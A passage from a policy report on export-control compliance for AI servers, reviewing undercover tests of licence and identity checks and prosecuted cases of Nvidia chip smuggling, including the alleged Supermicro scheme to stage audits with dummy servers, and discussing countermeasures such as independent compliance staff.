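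Site visits were standard by the time GAO tried again. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes how investigators set up three companies and rented an empty room for each. Officials who visited two of them looked closely enough to refuse a licence, but an official accepted the third company's assurances and granted one. The investigators altered the licence, and two sellers agreed to supply radioactive material that together came to a more dangerous quantity than it allowed. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, blamed the approval on the third office's failure to follow the full procedure, which the other two had followed. The state revoked the licence, and the NRC and the states retrained all their licensing and inspection staff.

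Counting Maryland, GAO sent four applications to offices that required a site visit, and three of the applications failed. That 75% is fairly close to the earlier example's assumption that a visit exposes 90% of false buyers, but four cases are too few to establish a rate, and the investigators had not tried to furnish the rooms.

GAO next tested the sellers directly. According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the investigators created five shell companies with websites and counterfeit licences. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American vendors took payment and shipped radioactive material, which the investigators refused on delivery. The rules let a vendor accept a copy of the licence as proof. A third vendor, based abroad, contacted the state regulator before selling, although US rules did not require it to and it risked losing the sale.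 The regulator recognised the forgery and called the FBI.

Across the three tests, six sellers accepted a false licence, and the one seller that contacted a regulator discovered that the licence was false. This check took very little effort. A server maker could similarly verify a data centre's letter by calling the data centre on a number it had found independently, although that would not help if the data centre were part of the scheme.

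GAO urged the NRC in 2016 and again in 2022 to make sellers confirm these licences with the regulator. The NRC agreed with the idea but saw no basis for an immediate order, and began writing a rule instead. In March 2024 the commissioners could not reach a decision on the draft rule. GAO records no further action as of March 2026. Sellers of larger quantities already have to verify the licence with the regulator or in its database. GAO did not test these sellers, but pointed out that a buyer could reach a larger quantity by combining small orders from several vendors.

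### Firms that sell shell companies

Each of GAO's tests involved a handful of sellers. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, they said they wanted to set up a company and valued confidentiality, and asked which identity documents the firm would need. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international rules against money laundering, requires that authorities be able to find a company's real owner. In practice, they can do this only if the firm collects proof of identity. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the firm asked for a certified copy of an official photo document.

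Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no document at all. To show what this means for a customer, the researchers calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach to get one offer of an untraceable company:

count = 1 ÷ (share of all approaches that produce such an offer)

In the international sample the share was 8.4%, so a buyer would need an average of 12 attempts to get such an offer. The earlier calculation about refused buyers trying another seller assumed three or five attempts, but here each attempt takes only one email, so a buyer can easily make 12. The average was 7.8 in developed countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. In Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, no firm made such an offer. According to the study, several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect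 records, which suggests that the check works where somebody enforces it.

The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. The main results for the international sample are shares of all emails sent. The remaining firms asked for some identification, but not certified copies.

| Version of the email | No identity document needed | Certified documents needed | Refused | No reply |
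| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultant from a low-risk country | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Procurement consultant from a country known for corruption | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Consultant to Muslim charities, from a country associated with terrorism | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Mentions the FATF rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentions the rule and penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
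| Offers extra money for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

Signs of corruption made almost no difference to the chance of getting an untraceable company. They reduced requests for certified documents, which the authors find especially worrying, but most of that drop came from firms that never replied. Among firms that replied, 34% asked the low-risk consultant for certified documents and 33% asked the corruption-risk one. The terrorism profile, by contrast, led to a statistically significant drop in the share of untraceable offers.

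Mentioning the rule had little effect, so firms probably weren't breaking it out of ignorance. Mentioning FATF penalties had no significant effect on untraceable offers either. But in a separate sample of American firms, telling them that the Internal Revenue Service enforced disclosure cut such offers from 11.1% to 7.6%. The threat seems to have worked better when it came from an agency the firms already dealt with. When offered extra money, fewer firms asked for certified documents, but fewer also offered a company without asking for any documents, though the second change was not statistically significant.

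Some firms that didn't reply could have been screening out risky buyers. To test this, the researchers sent a message to firms that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that as well, so most of the non-replies had nothing to do with risk. But firms failed to reply to the terrorism profile 13 percentage points more often than to the low-risk one, so some must have been screening.

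If silence and refusal both count as turning a customer away, firms turned away 68% of the terrorism-risk customers and 56% of the low-risk ones. They were therefore only 1.2 times as likely to turn away a terrorism-risk customer as a low-risk one, while the seller in the earlier screening example was 14 times as likely to flag a false order as an honest one. If 2% of customers were dangerous, learning that one of these firms had turned a customer away would raise the estimated chance that the customer was dangerous to only 2.4%.

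The researchers asked for offers but never bought a company, so some firms might have requested documents before completing the sale. The results therefore probably somewhat understate how often firms ask for documents.

A repeat in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement, even though many governments had tightened their rules since the first round. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report about 5,400 new approaches. The share of untraceable offers was 10%, against 8.7% for both original samples combined, and requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real. Some governments had also opened public registers of company owners between the rounds, but the British register did not verify its entries and listed an owner named Jesus Christ, resident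 in "Heaven". A server maker that looks up a buyer's owners in such a register may only find what the buyer claimed.

### Banks

For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and asked internationally connected banks around the world to open accounts for them. Some companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Banks have large compliance departments and have paid heavy fines, but they barely distinguished between the two groups, if at all, in how often they responded, offered an account or properly identified the owners.

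The amount of money offered made no difference either. This is a problem for the inequality in the previous section, which assumes that a seller weighs its profit against the expected penalty. The authors think the banks may instead have applied the same routine to everyone who wrote in. If server makers do the same, a larger fine will change little until someone rewrites the order form, and a compulsory step such as a call to the data centre may be more useful than a long list of red flags that staff must interpret.

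### Would a $50 million order get more scrutiny?

A $50 million server order would almost certainly get more scrutiny than GAO's purchases did. It is nearly 14,000 times the size of GAO's largest purchase in 2009, and no server maker would accept it by email with a credit card. The seller's managers, lawyers and engineers would all see the order and question the buyer about the site. GAO's fictitious companies had only a mailbox or an empty room, so they would probably have failed this questioning.

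But much of the extra scrutiny of a large order, such as a credit check or a deposit, is meant to protect the seller from a buyer who cannot pay. A well-funded smuggler could meet these requirements. The body-armour seller's call to the card company was a similar check on a smaller scale.

The buyer will also make more effort than GAO's investigators, who had small budgets and had to follow safety rules. Somebody who expects to make millions of dollars from diverting servers can furnish an office, hire an engineer to answer technical questions and rent space in a working data centre for the day of the visit. The undercover results are therefore a poor estimate of how often server makers miss false buyers, and the true rate could be higher or lower. They are better evidence about particular checks. Checks that relied on forms and copied documents repeatedly failed to catch false buyers, while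 visits and calls to the documents' issuers often caught them.

The tests also cover only some of the lies that matter for AI hardware. GAO's buyers and the fictitious consultants lied about who they were, and a few of GAO's buyers also lied about the use or destination of the goods. No test involved an established company with real premises and operations that planned to rent its machines to an undeclared customer.

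Investigators could test server makers without spending $50 million. GAO counted its oscilloscope purchase as a success once the seller confirmed in writing that the sale would go through, and its 2007 test ended with price quotes and commitments to ship. A test of AI server makers could stop at the same point, and investigators could record which questions each seller had asked by then. This test would miss any checks the seller makes between the quote and delivery, so investigators would also need to ask each seller afterwards what it would have done next, as GAO did in 2009.

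## Shell companies that obtained AI servers

Some of the companies in American smuggling cases would have looked little more convincing on inspection than GAO's fictitious buyers. Of two that each obtained hundreds of AI chips, one was an estate agency in name only and the other used vacant offices as its address.

Most of the evidence comes from prosecutors. A criminal complaint (an investigator's sworn case for an arrest) or an indictment (a grand jury's formal charge) is not a finding of guilt. A guilty plea is stronger evidence because the defendant admits the facts. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers prosecutions of 14 defendants, some of whom have pleaded guilty. A court excluded key evidence in one of the five cases, which EconoTimes does not identify, so at least one of the government's accounts may be harder to prove than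 it appears.

### Janford Realtor

In November 2025, federal agents arrested four people over exports of Nvidia chips through Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two of the four, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled Janford, which had never taken part in a property transaction. Prosecutors say the group sent 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports: ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and 50 separate H200s. Wire transfers from China totaling more than $3.89 million funded the scheme.

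According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the indictment, Ho, Li and a third defendant, Jing Chen, found customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and another US company. Prosecutors say the conspirators lied about the destination and routed the chips through Malaysia and Thailand. The Justice Department's summary does not specify which document contained the lie.

Some property companies build data centres, so they can have an honest reason to buy AI servers. But a realtor is an estate agent, not a developer, and a seller could have asked Janford which building the servers were for. The seller could also have searched Florida's public register of licensed estate agents in minutes, though a licence would show only that Janford was allowed to do business, not that it had done any.

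Brian Raymond, whose Alabama electronics company supplied the chips, was best placed to question Janford, the buyer, but prosecutors have charged him as a member of the conspiracy. OODA Loop's *Four Americans Charged with Smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE Supercomputers to China* identifies his company as Bitworks, a distributor of AI hardware, and reports that it acquired the goods legally before selling them to Janford. If the charges are true, Bitworks was not deceived. The companies that supplied Bitworks could have been, but they would have seen a distributor with an ordinary reason to buy chips. They would have learned about Janford only if they had asked who the next customer was and Bitworks had answered truthfully.

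### Hao Global

The best-established case is Hao Global, a company near Houston. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had kept it dormant since 2014, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). In October 2024 it began buying expensive computer hardware. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hsu and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, and he faced up to ten years in prison.

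Published totals for the case differ because they measure different things. Hao Global agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160.8 million. The Justice Department's figure of "at least $160 million" covers chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export. In a sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint*, BIS agent Christopher O'Neill (2025) puts Hao Global's purchases from its main supplier at no less than $60 million. Click2Houston reports that investigators estimate about $50 million of restricted technology reached China.

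The Wire China identifies the supplier, which court papers do not name, as Lenovo, and uses Hsu's plea agreement to describe two orders. In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, each a circuit board for eight chips, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Hong Kong via Singapore.

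Lenovo told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Lenovo had therefore collected the usual documents, but they were false. GAO found the same weakness in domestic sales when it tested sellers of military parts in 2009.

Lenovo's defence is weaker for the second order. In January 2025 Hsu ordered 300 baseboards for $55.6 million and named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. This gave Lenovo reason to expect an export, and it could have asked where the boards would be used. Servers built around 300 of these boards would need about 3 megawatts, so the Thai company should have been able to name a data centre and confirm the order itself. Erich Grunewald, whose auditing proposals appear above, asks in The Wire China whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence. Lenovo says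 it has a rigorous compliance programme and fully cooperated with the authorities, and the magazine found nothing in the court papers suggesting that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

BIS, not the seller, stopped the second order. Its agents detained the first instalment in Atlanta in February 2025. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that the shipping information was incorrect and misclassified. Hao Global still scheduled another pickup at the same supplier's distribution centre for 14 March, according to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a second sworn account, this one by BIS agent Tyler Fox. It is unclear whether Lenovo knew about the detention by then. Investigators can have good reasons not to alert a suspect's supplier, but the supplier then judges the buyer without knowing the most important fact about it.

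### Facts that Lenovo could and could not see

A registry search would probably have made Hao Global look more legitimate, because it was a genuine, ten-year-old company that Hsu had not acquired from someone else. A seller that asked for past orders might have noticed the long period of inactivity before October 2024, though that alone would have been weak evidence. A visit would have been more useful, since the business addresses were vacant office suites in Sugar Land, Texas.

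Payments offered the clearest evidence, but banks were better placed than Lenovo to see it. The Wire China reports that Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as the deposit on the 300 boards. Lenovo saw only a payment from the customer named on the order. Over the whole scheme, Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, some of them routed through Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia.

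Other public facts connected Fortune Global to Shengda, a technology company in Shenzhen. Fortune Global's website registration listed a Shengda email address, and one of its suppliers had described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. A journalist could find these links once the court papers had revealed Fortune Global's name, but Lenovo had no reason to search for a company that did not appear in its order.

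### Relabelling as "SANDKYAN"

After the Atlanta detention, chips bound for China passed through warehouses around New York. O'Neill alleges that Fanyue Gong, the owner of a Brooklyn technology company, hired workers to cover Nvidia's labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN". Agents searched the web for the name and found no such company or brand. The export filings described the goods as adapters.

These lies were meant for freight companies and customs officials, who had several chances to notice them. The shipping company's filings listed the ultimate destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport, although BIS guidance treats a freight forwarder as a suspicious final destination. The field for the product's export classification was blank. The Colorado address of the company named as the American exporter was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. Agents found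 no valid bank account or business activity for it.

The New Jersey warehouse also had warning signs. Its orders listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents, which Fox says the paperwork would normally describe. On one pallet, agents found an invoice for 100 H200s that named an Australian company as the purchaser and Australia as the destination. The supplier who issued it may have seen an ordinary sale to an allied country. Only someone in the warehouse could see that the people holding the chips were relabelling Nvidia products.

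Investigators learned about the New Jersey pallets on 10 May 2025, and two days later an undercover agent watched the relabelling. When BIS removed the goods, the people waiting for them thought the undercover agent had stolen the shipment, and they offered $1 million to get it back. They sent six people to inspect the chips and wired the money to an account the government controlled. BIS then detained the goods, which were worth about $30.3 million.

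Fox also describes messages in which the alleged conspirators discussed what to tell BIS. Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia data centre services company with a parent in Beijing, took part, and the group considered presenting his company as the real customer. In a single chat message covering three kinds of product, one participant supplied wording for the end-user paperwork, claiming that the modules were spare stock for use in the United States and that the servers would run simulations for electric vehicles, education, healthcare and social media.

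The alleged smugglers found a statement and a website easy to produce, but they worried about bank records and dates. A document in the chat called one of their Colorado companies "a shell company that cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS" and suggested building it a simple website. It also warned that BIS might obtain a Singapore company's bank transfer records, and listed missing contracts, purchase orders and invoices. Yuan pointed out that the dates would not fit if his company suddenly became the customer.

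A seller can ask for the buyer's contract with the end user and check that its dates, quantities and payments match the order. A buyer who had prepared a consistent set of forgeries before ordering would still pass, but passing this check takes more work than filling in a form.

Another shipment shows why a seller or forwarder should repeat its checks if the paperwork names a new recipient. A Massachusetts retailer had sold 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, to a company in Singapore. When agents found the chips in a warehouse, the packing slip listed a German company as the recipient. An employee of a technology company in Shenzhen had registered the German company at a German consulate in China, using a Chinese passport. Within days of the agents' visit, new documents listed Taiwan as the destination instead.

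Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty and were facing a jury trial in Houston when The Wire China wrote about the case in early 2026.

### Earthmade Computer and other shipments from Los Angeles

A company that sells computers has a more plausible reason to order servers than an estate agency does. Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a technology company in City of Industry, near Los Angeles. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Lui on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) lists the counts as conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Some outlets wrongly reported that he had been convicted.

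Prosecutors say Lui and others used Earthmade to buy the servers in 2023 and 2024, submitted false documents naming permissible end users and destinations, and sent the machines to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that one order was for 27 servers costing about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers. Those could need about 10 megawatts of power, and someone should have been able to say where they were running. But a seller that received orders for a few dozen servers at a time would have had to add them up to notice the scale.

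Earthmade's funding was also odd. Between January and October 2024, it received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia, which would normally charge for moving servers rather than pay for them. As with Hao Global, however, the supplier would have received its payment from Earthmade, and a search would have confirmed that Earthmade was in the computer business.

EconoTimes describes, without naming the company, a Los Angeles case in which the papers for shipments to Malaysia or Singapore looked valid when the goods left the United States. Prosecutors said that neither destination required a licence at the time. The alleged routes of Earthmade and ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, both fit this description. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people with using ALX to send chips to China. They said ALX had made at least 20 shipments to freight companies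 in Singapore and Malaysia but was paid by companies in Hong Kong and China. ALX was founded shortly after the chip controls began.

Under the November 2026 rule, a licensing officer would now review many such shipments. But the rule's exemption for buyers with American headquarters needs careful policing, because Janford, Hao Global, Earthmade and ALX were all American companies.

### Charges in Singapore and Taiwan

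In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud by false representation for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who the end users would be. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors accuse two of the men of assuring suppliers in 2024 that the goods would go only to the authorised end users, and the third of telling a supplier in 2023 that the end user would be Luxuriate Your Life, a company that sold computer equipment. The prosecution put the value of the transactions at $390 million. In May 2025 the court adjourned the case until August to give the police more time.

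Singapore's law minister said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia, and that investigators did not yet know whether the servers had stayed there. Under American export law, the case could depend on whether they had. The Singapore charge depends on whether the men knowingly lied to the supplier. Prosecutors therefore do not have to trace every server to its final location, but they must show that the end-user statement was false when the men made it, and that the men had not simply changed a sincere plan after the sale.

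Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026. According to EconoTimes, the prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the H200, entered China. If so, 57% of the servers were diverted, and a spot check of one server chosen at random would have had a 43% chance of finding one that had not entered China.

### Why prosecuted cases are a skewed sample

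These cases leave out schemes that nobody discovered, so they probably make smugglers look more careless than they are. If half of all schemes were careless, and investigators found 50% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones, careless schemes would make up 83% of those discovered.

Operation Gatekeeper, the investigation that covered Hao Global and the relabelling, depended partly on luck. Agents were tipped off about the New Jersey pallets while the goods were still there, and The Wire China could not establish by whom. The chips were also in the United States, where agents could enter a warehouse, seize its contents and arrest people. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told the magazine that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but that this scheme operated inside the United States, where enforcement is much more active. A front company that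 took delivery in Malaysia would have been harder to catch, so American companies are probably overrepresented in the court records.

Filled orders placed by outsiders are also only part of the problem. The US Department of Justice accuses people connected with Super Micro of deceiving the server maker from within, and has charged three others over unfilled orders placed in the names of Thai companies. Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips have to rely on evidence other than prosecutions.

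### What a web search would have exposed

Web and registry searches work best against invented brands and companies with no real business. In these cases, though, most of them appeared on shipping papers after the original seller had been paid. Lenovo was instead told, falsely, that a particular customer would use the chips, and a search of Hao Global's own records would not have disproved that. The table covers the claims with enough public detail to judge, and treats unproved allegations as true for comparison.

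| Claim | Would a web or registry search have exposed it? | Other evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Janford was an estate agency | Probably, but its supplier was allegedly part of the scheme | No property deals |
| Hao Global was buying for an American user | Probably not; the company was genuine and ten years old | Vacant offices; money from China |
| Hao Global was buying for a Thai AI company | Not if the Thai company existed | A call to the Thai company; details of its data centre |
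| A Colorado company was exporting the goods | Probably, if the search showed that its address was a co-working space | No valid bank account or business activity |
| The goods were SANDKYAN adapters | Yes; agents found no such brand | Nvidia labels under the new ones |
| A German company would receive 85 chips | Probably, if the search reached its registration papers | An address in common with the Colorado company |
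| Earthmade's servers were for permitted users in Malaysia or Singapore | Probably not; Earthmade was a computer company | $176 million from two shipping companies |
| ALX's shipments were for recipients in Singapore and Malaysia | Partly; a search could show that the recipients were freight companies | Payments from Hong Kong and China |
| Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user | Probably not; it sold computer equipment | An inspection after delivery |

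## Sales staff who deceived their own company

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan allege that the false claim at Supermicro came from two of the company's own managers, whereas in most of the cases above it came from outside the server maker. In an indictment unsealed on 19 March 2026, they charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Sun has since pleaded guilty, which strengthens the government's account, but Liaw denies the charges and no jury has heard the evidence.

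### A buyer directed by the sellers

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The servers allegedly went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, before a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

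Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

These purchases grew very quickly. Company-1 was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, accounting for $99.7 million of revenue (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*). That fiscal year ended in June 2024, so nearly all of the $2.5 billion must have come in the next 18 months. Such growth warranted questions, but it did not prove anything at the time. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, also grew quickly, from about $230 million in revenue in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024.

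The rush in spring 2025 also had a plausible explanation. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 13 May, and honest buyers wanted their servers before then too. Liaw texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Prosecutors have that text, but the compliance team presumably did not have it at the time.

*US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (The Star, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's unnamed sources identify Company-1 as OBON Corp, a Bangkok company with a central role in Thailand's national AI programme, and Alibaba as one of several final customers. The indictment names neither company, and US authorities have not publicly accused either (Quartz, 2026). Alibaba denies any business relationship with Supermicro or OBON, and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. If Bloomberg's sources are right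 about Company-1, a web search would have made its orders look more credible.

### Shipment holds and false leases

Supermicro's compliance team became concerned as Company-1's purchases grew, and it put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang took steps to have the holds removed. The defendants and Company-1's executives also allegedly prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user and used encrypted messaging apps to agree on their answers.

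The compliance team had reason to ask whether Company-1 had enough data centre capacity for what it was buying. Prosecutors allege that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that it did. A general manager at a server maker can find out which documents the company will want and how closely anyone will read them, while an outside smuggler has to guess. The compliance team could still have called the landlords named in the leases.

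An audit in late 2024 had a simpler problem. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, who worked for Supermicro, to carry it out.

A committee of Supermicro's board also examined exports that year, after the accounting firm EY resigned as the company's auditor. According to the committee's summary, quoted in the newsletter Deep Quarry, it reviewed 11 export transactions that EY had noted, searched selected emails and collected documents from 34 people. It found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls, though by the prosecutors' dates the scheme was already under way. The committee checked whether each transaction complied with the law at the time of shipment. A sale to a false end user can appear to comply if its paperwork is consistent, and a search of company email will not find messages sent on encrypted apps.

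### The audit that counted 2,107 servers

Supermicro scheduled a more rigorous audit for August 2025. Prosecutors say the servers had gone to China by then, so the defendants filled Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. Sun planned for about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse.

The audit recorded 2,107 units in three warehouses. According to the indictment, as reported by the television station KEYT, one of the compliance auditors was elsewhere at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, and Sun sent photos and videos of the staged servers instead. When Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly, Liaw replied "That's spectacular!" and placed more orders within days.

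Switching servers on would expose replicas that a count would miss. An auditor who chose five boxes at random and had the contents switched on would have found five dummies. Even if half of the servers had been real, there would have been only about a 3% chance that all five worked. Keeping the servers in warehouses was also suspicious, because Company-1 had supposedly bought them for its own operations, and AI servers lose value so quickly that an honest owner would want them running in a data centre. If they were eight-chip H100 machines, running all 2,107 would have taken about 21 megawatts, and the auditors could have asked for the electricity bill. None of these checks helps if the auditor is off site and accepts pictures from the people under audit.

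### The government's inspection

In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to check on Company-1's purchases. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for the visit by loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the two brokers. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection. During the visit, Sun allegedly called himself "Michael", claimed to work for Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

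It is unclear whether the officer believed him. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in a letter that the scheme had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team (Supermicro, 2026), but the Department of Justice describes the staging only as an attempt to pass the inspection.

The department credits the FBI with uncovering the conspiracy but does not explain what made investigators suspicious. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, three months after the inspection. That is quick for a case built on two years of orders and private messages, so BIS may well have suspected Company-1 before it sent the officer. Supermicro does not seem to have exposed the scheme. According to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), prosecutors informed the company of the indictment on the day it was unsealed.

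### The defendants and the company

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The original indictment charged each defendant with only three counts. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which seems inconsistent with a plea in October. Under the agreement, Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it. Sun is under home detention in New York, and the court has set sentencing for 8 September 2027.

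Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after the defence revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro for documents. EconoTimes now gives 3 May 2027 as his court date. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

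Prosecutors have charged neither Supermicro nor Nvidia. In August 2026 Supermicro announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company published few details, as Gerut (2026) notes in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, but said it had disciplined staff in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some of them, for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. In July Taiwanese authorities had detained four Supermicro employees for questioning about sales to a technology company. Shareholders have since sued, as Morales (2026) reports in *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive's wife knew about illicit*. Their allegation that a former chief growth officer must have known about the illicit sales is also unproved.

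Supermicro calls itself a victim, but it received the revenue. Prosecutors chose not to charge the company in March, but a later case is still possible because the law can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm. In 2006, Supermicro pleaded guilty to exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003. Officials said its senior director of strategic sales knew about the embargo or had reason to. Supermicro paid about $455,000 in all to three agencies and set up an in-house export control programme.

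### False licences at MKS Instruments

A smaller case from Shanghai shows that an insider can also get around government export licensing. Qiang Hu was a sales manager at the Chinese subsidiary of MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company that makes pressure transducers. These sensors measure gas pressure in chip factories. Because they are also used in the centrifuges that enrich uranium, MKS needed licences to export them to China.

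Federal prosecutors in Boston said that from 2007 Hu and others caused the export of thousands of transducers, worth more than $6.5 million, to buyers that the licences did not cover. Sometimes they used a licence for a genuine MKS customer and delivered the goods to someone else. They also obtained licences in the name of a front company. Agents arrested Hu in Massachusetts in May 2012. Hu pleaded guilty in 2013 and received a 34-month prison sentence in 2014. MKS was not a target of the investigation.

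The US government had examined these sales in advance, which it did not do for most AI servers going to Southeast Asia before November 2026. But the licensing officers relied on an application that named a plausible factory, and the people who supplied that name knew the sensors would go elsewhere. The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries has the same weakness. It will stop an insider only if BIS checks the buyer independently of the seller's sales staff.

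### Why extra checks may not help

KYC rules depend on the seller wanting to know who its customer is. But in all but the smallest companies, the compliance team learns about customers mostly from the salespeople. Salespeople who profit from an order may have no more reason to tell the truth than the buyer does.

Suppose a seller makes three independent checks, each of which catches 70% of false orders. Together they miss 2.7%. Now suppose one false order in ten has an accomplice in the sales department who can defeat all three. The seller then misses 12.4% of false orders, and the orders with accomplices account for four-fifths of those. A fourth check of the same kind would lower the figure only to 10.7%. The seller would gain much more from one check that its sales staff cannot influence.

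*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, calls for stronger due diligence laws and more resources for BIS in response to the case. Supermicro's compliance team had already held shipments and audited the customer, so a law requiring those steps would have changed little. Extra resources for BIS look more useful, because a sales manager can't choose which officer BIS sends.

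### Independent compliance staff

Fortune (2026) quotes an outside expert, Rybicki, who saw "serious compliance failures" in the allegations but also called the scheme "pretty sophisticated". Supermicro's compliance staff could stop a shipment but apparently lacked the independence to keep it on hold. A company could allow only its compliance department to lift a hold, and require it to record who asked for the release.

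Many companies try to protect compliance officers by having them report to the board. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that a new compliance officer would report to both its chief executive and its board, according to EconoTimes. But Liaw sat on Supermicro's board, so it would be safer for compliance officers to report to a committee of directors with no role in sales.

Audits need similar protection. If someone outside the sales department had assigned the auditor at random, Chang could not have picked a friendly one. A sales manager would also find it harder to choose among the accredited private auditors that Aarne and Grunewald propose, as long as the seller did not hire them. But the customer can just as easily buy dinner for an outside auditor, so someone still has to check that the auditor went into the warehouse.

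### Pay that does not depend on sales

Prosecutors say the defendants acted to drive sales and generate revenue. A salesperson on a 0.5% commission would have earned about $2.5 million from the $510 million of servers diverted in spring 2025. A company could pay staff who sell controlled goods a flat salary, or hold back the commission until someone confirms that the servers are running at the declared site.

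Either measure would weaken the incentive for ordinary sales staff to deceive the company, but would do little to deter a co-founder who owns shares or a broker whose income comes from the other side of the deal. Holding back commission also gives the salesperson another reason to stage the later inspection, because their pay would depend on it.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

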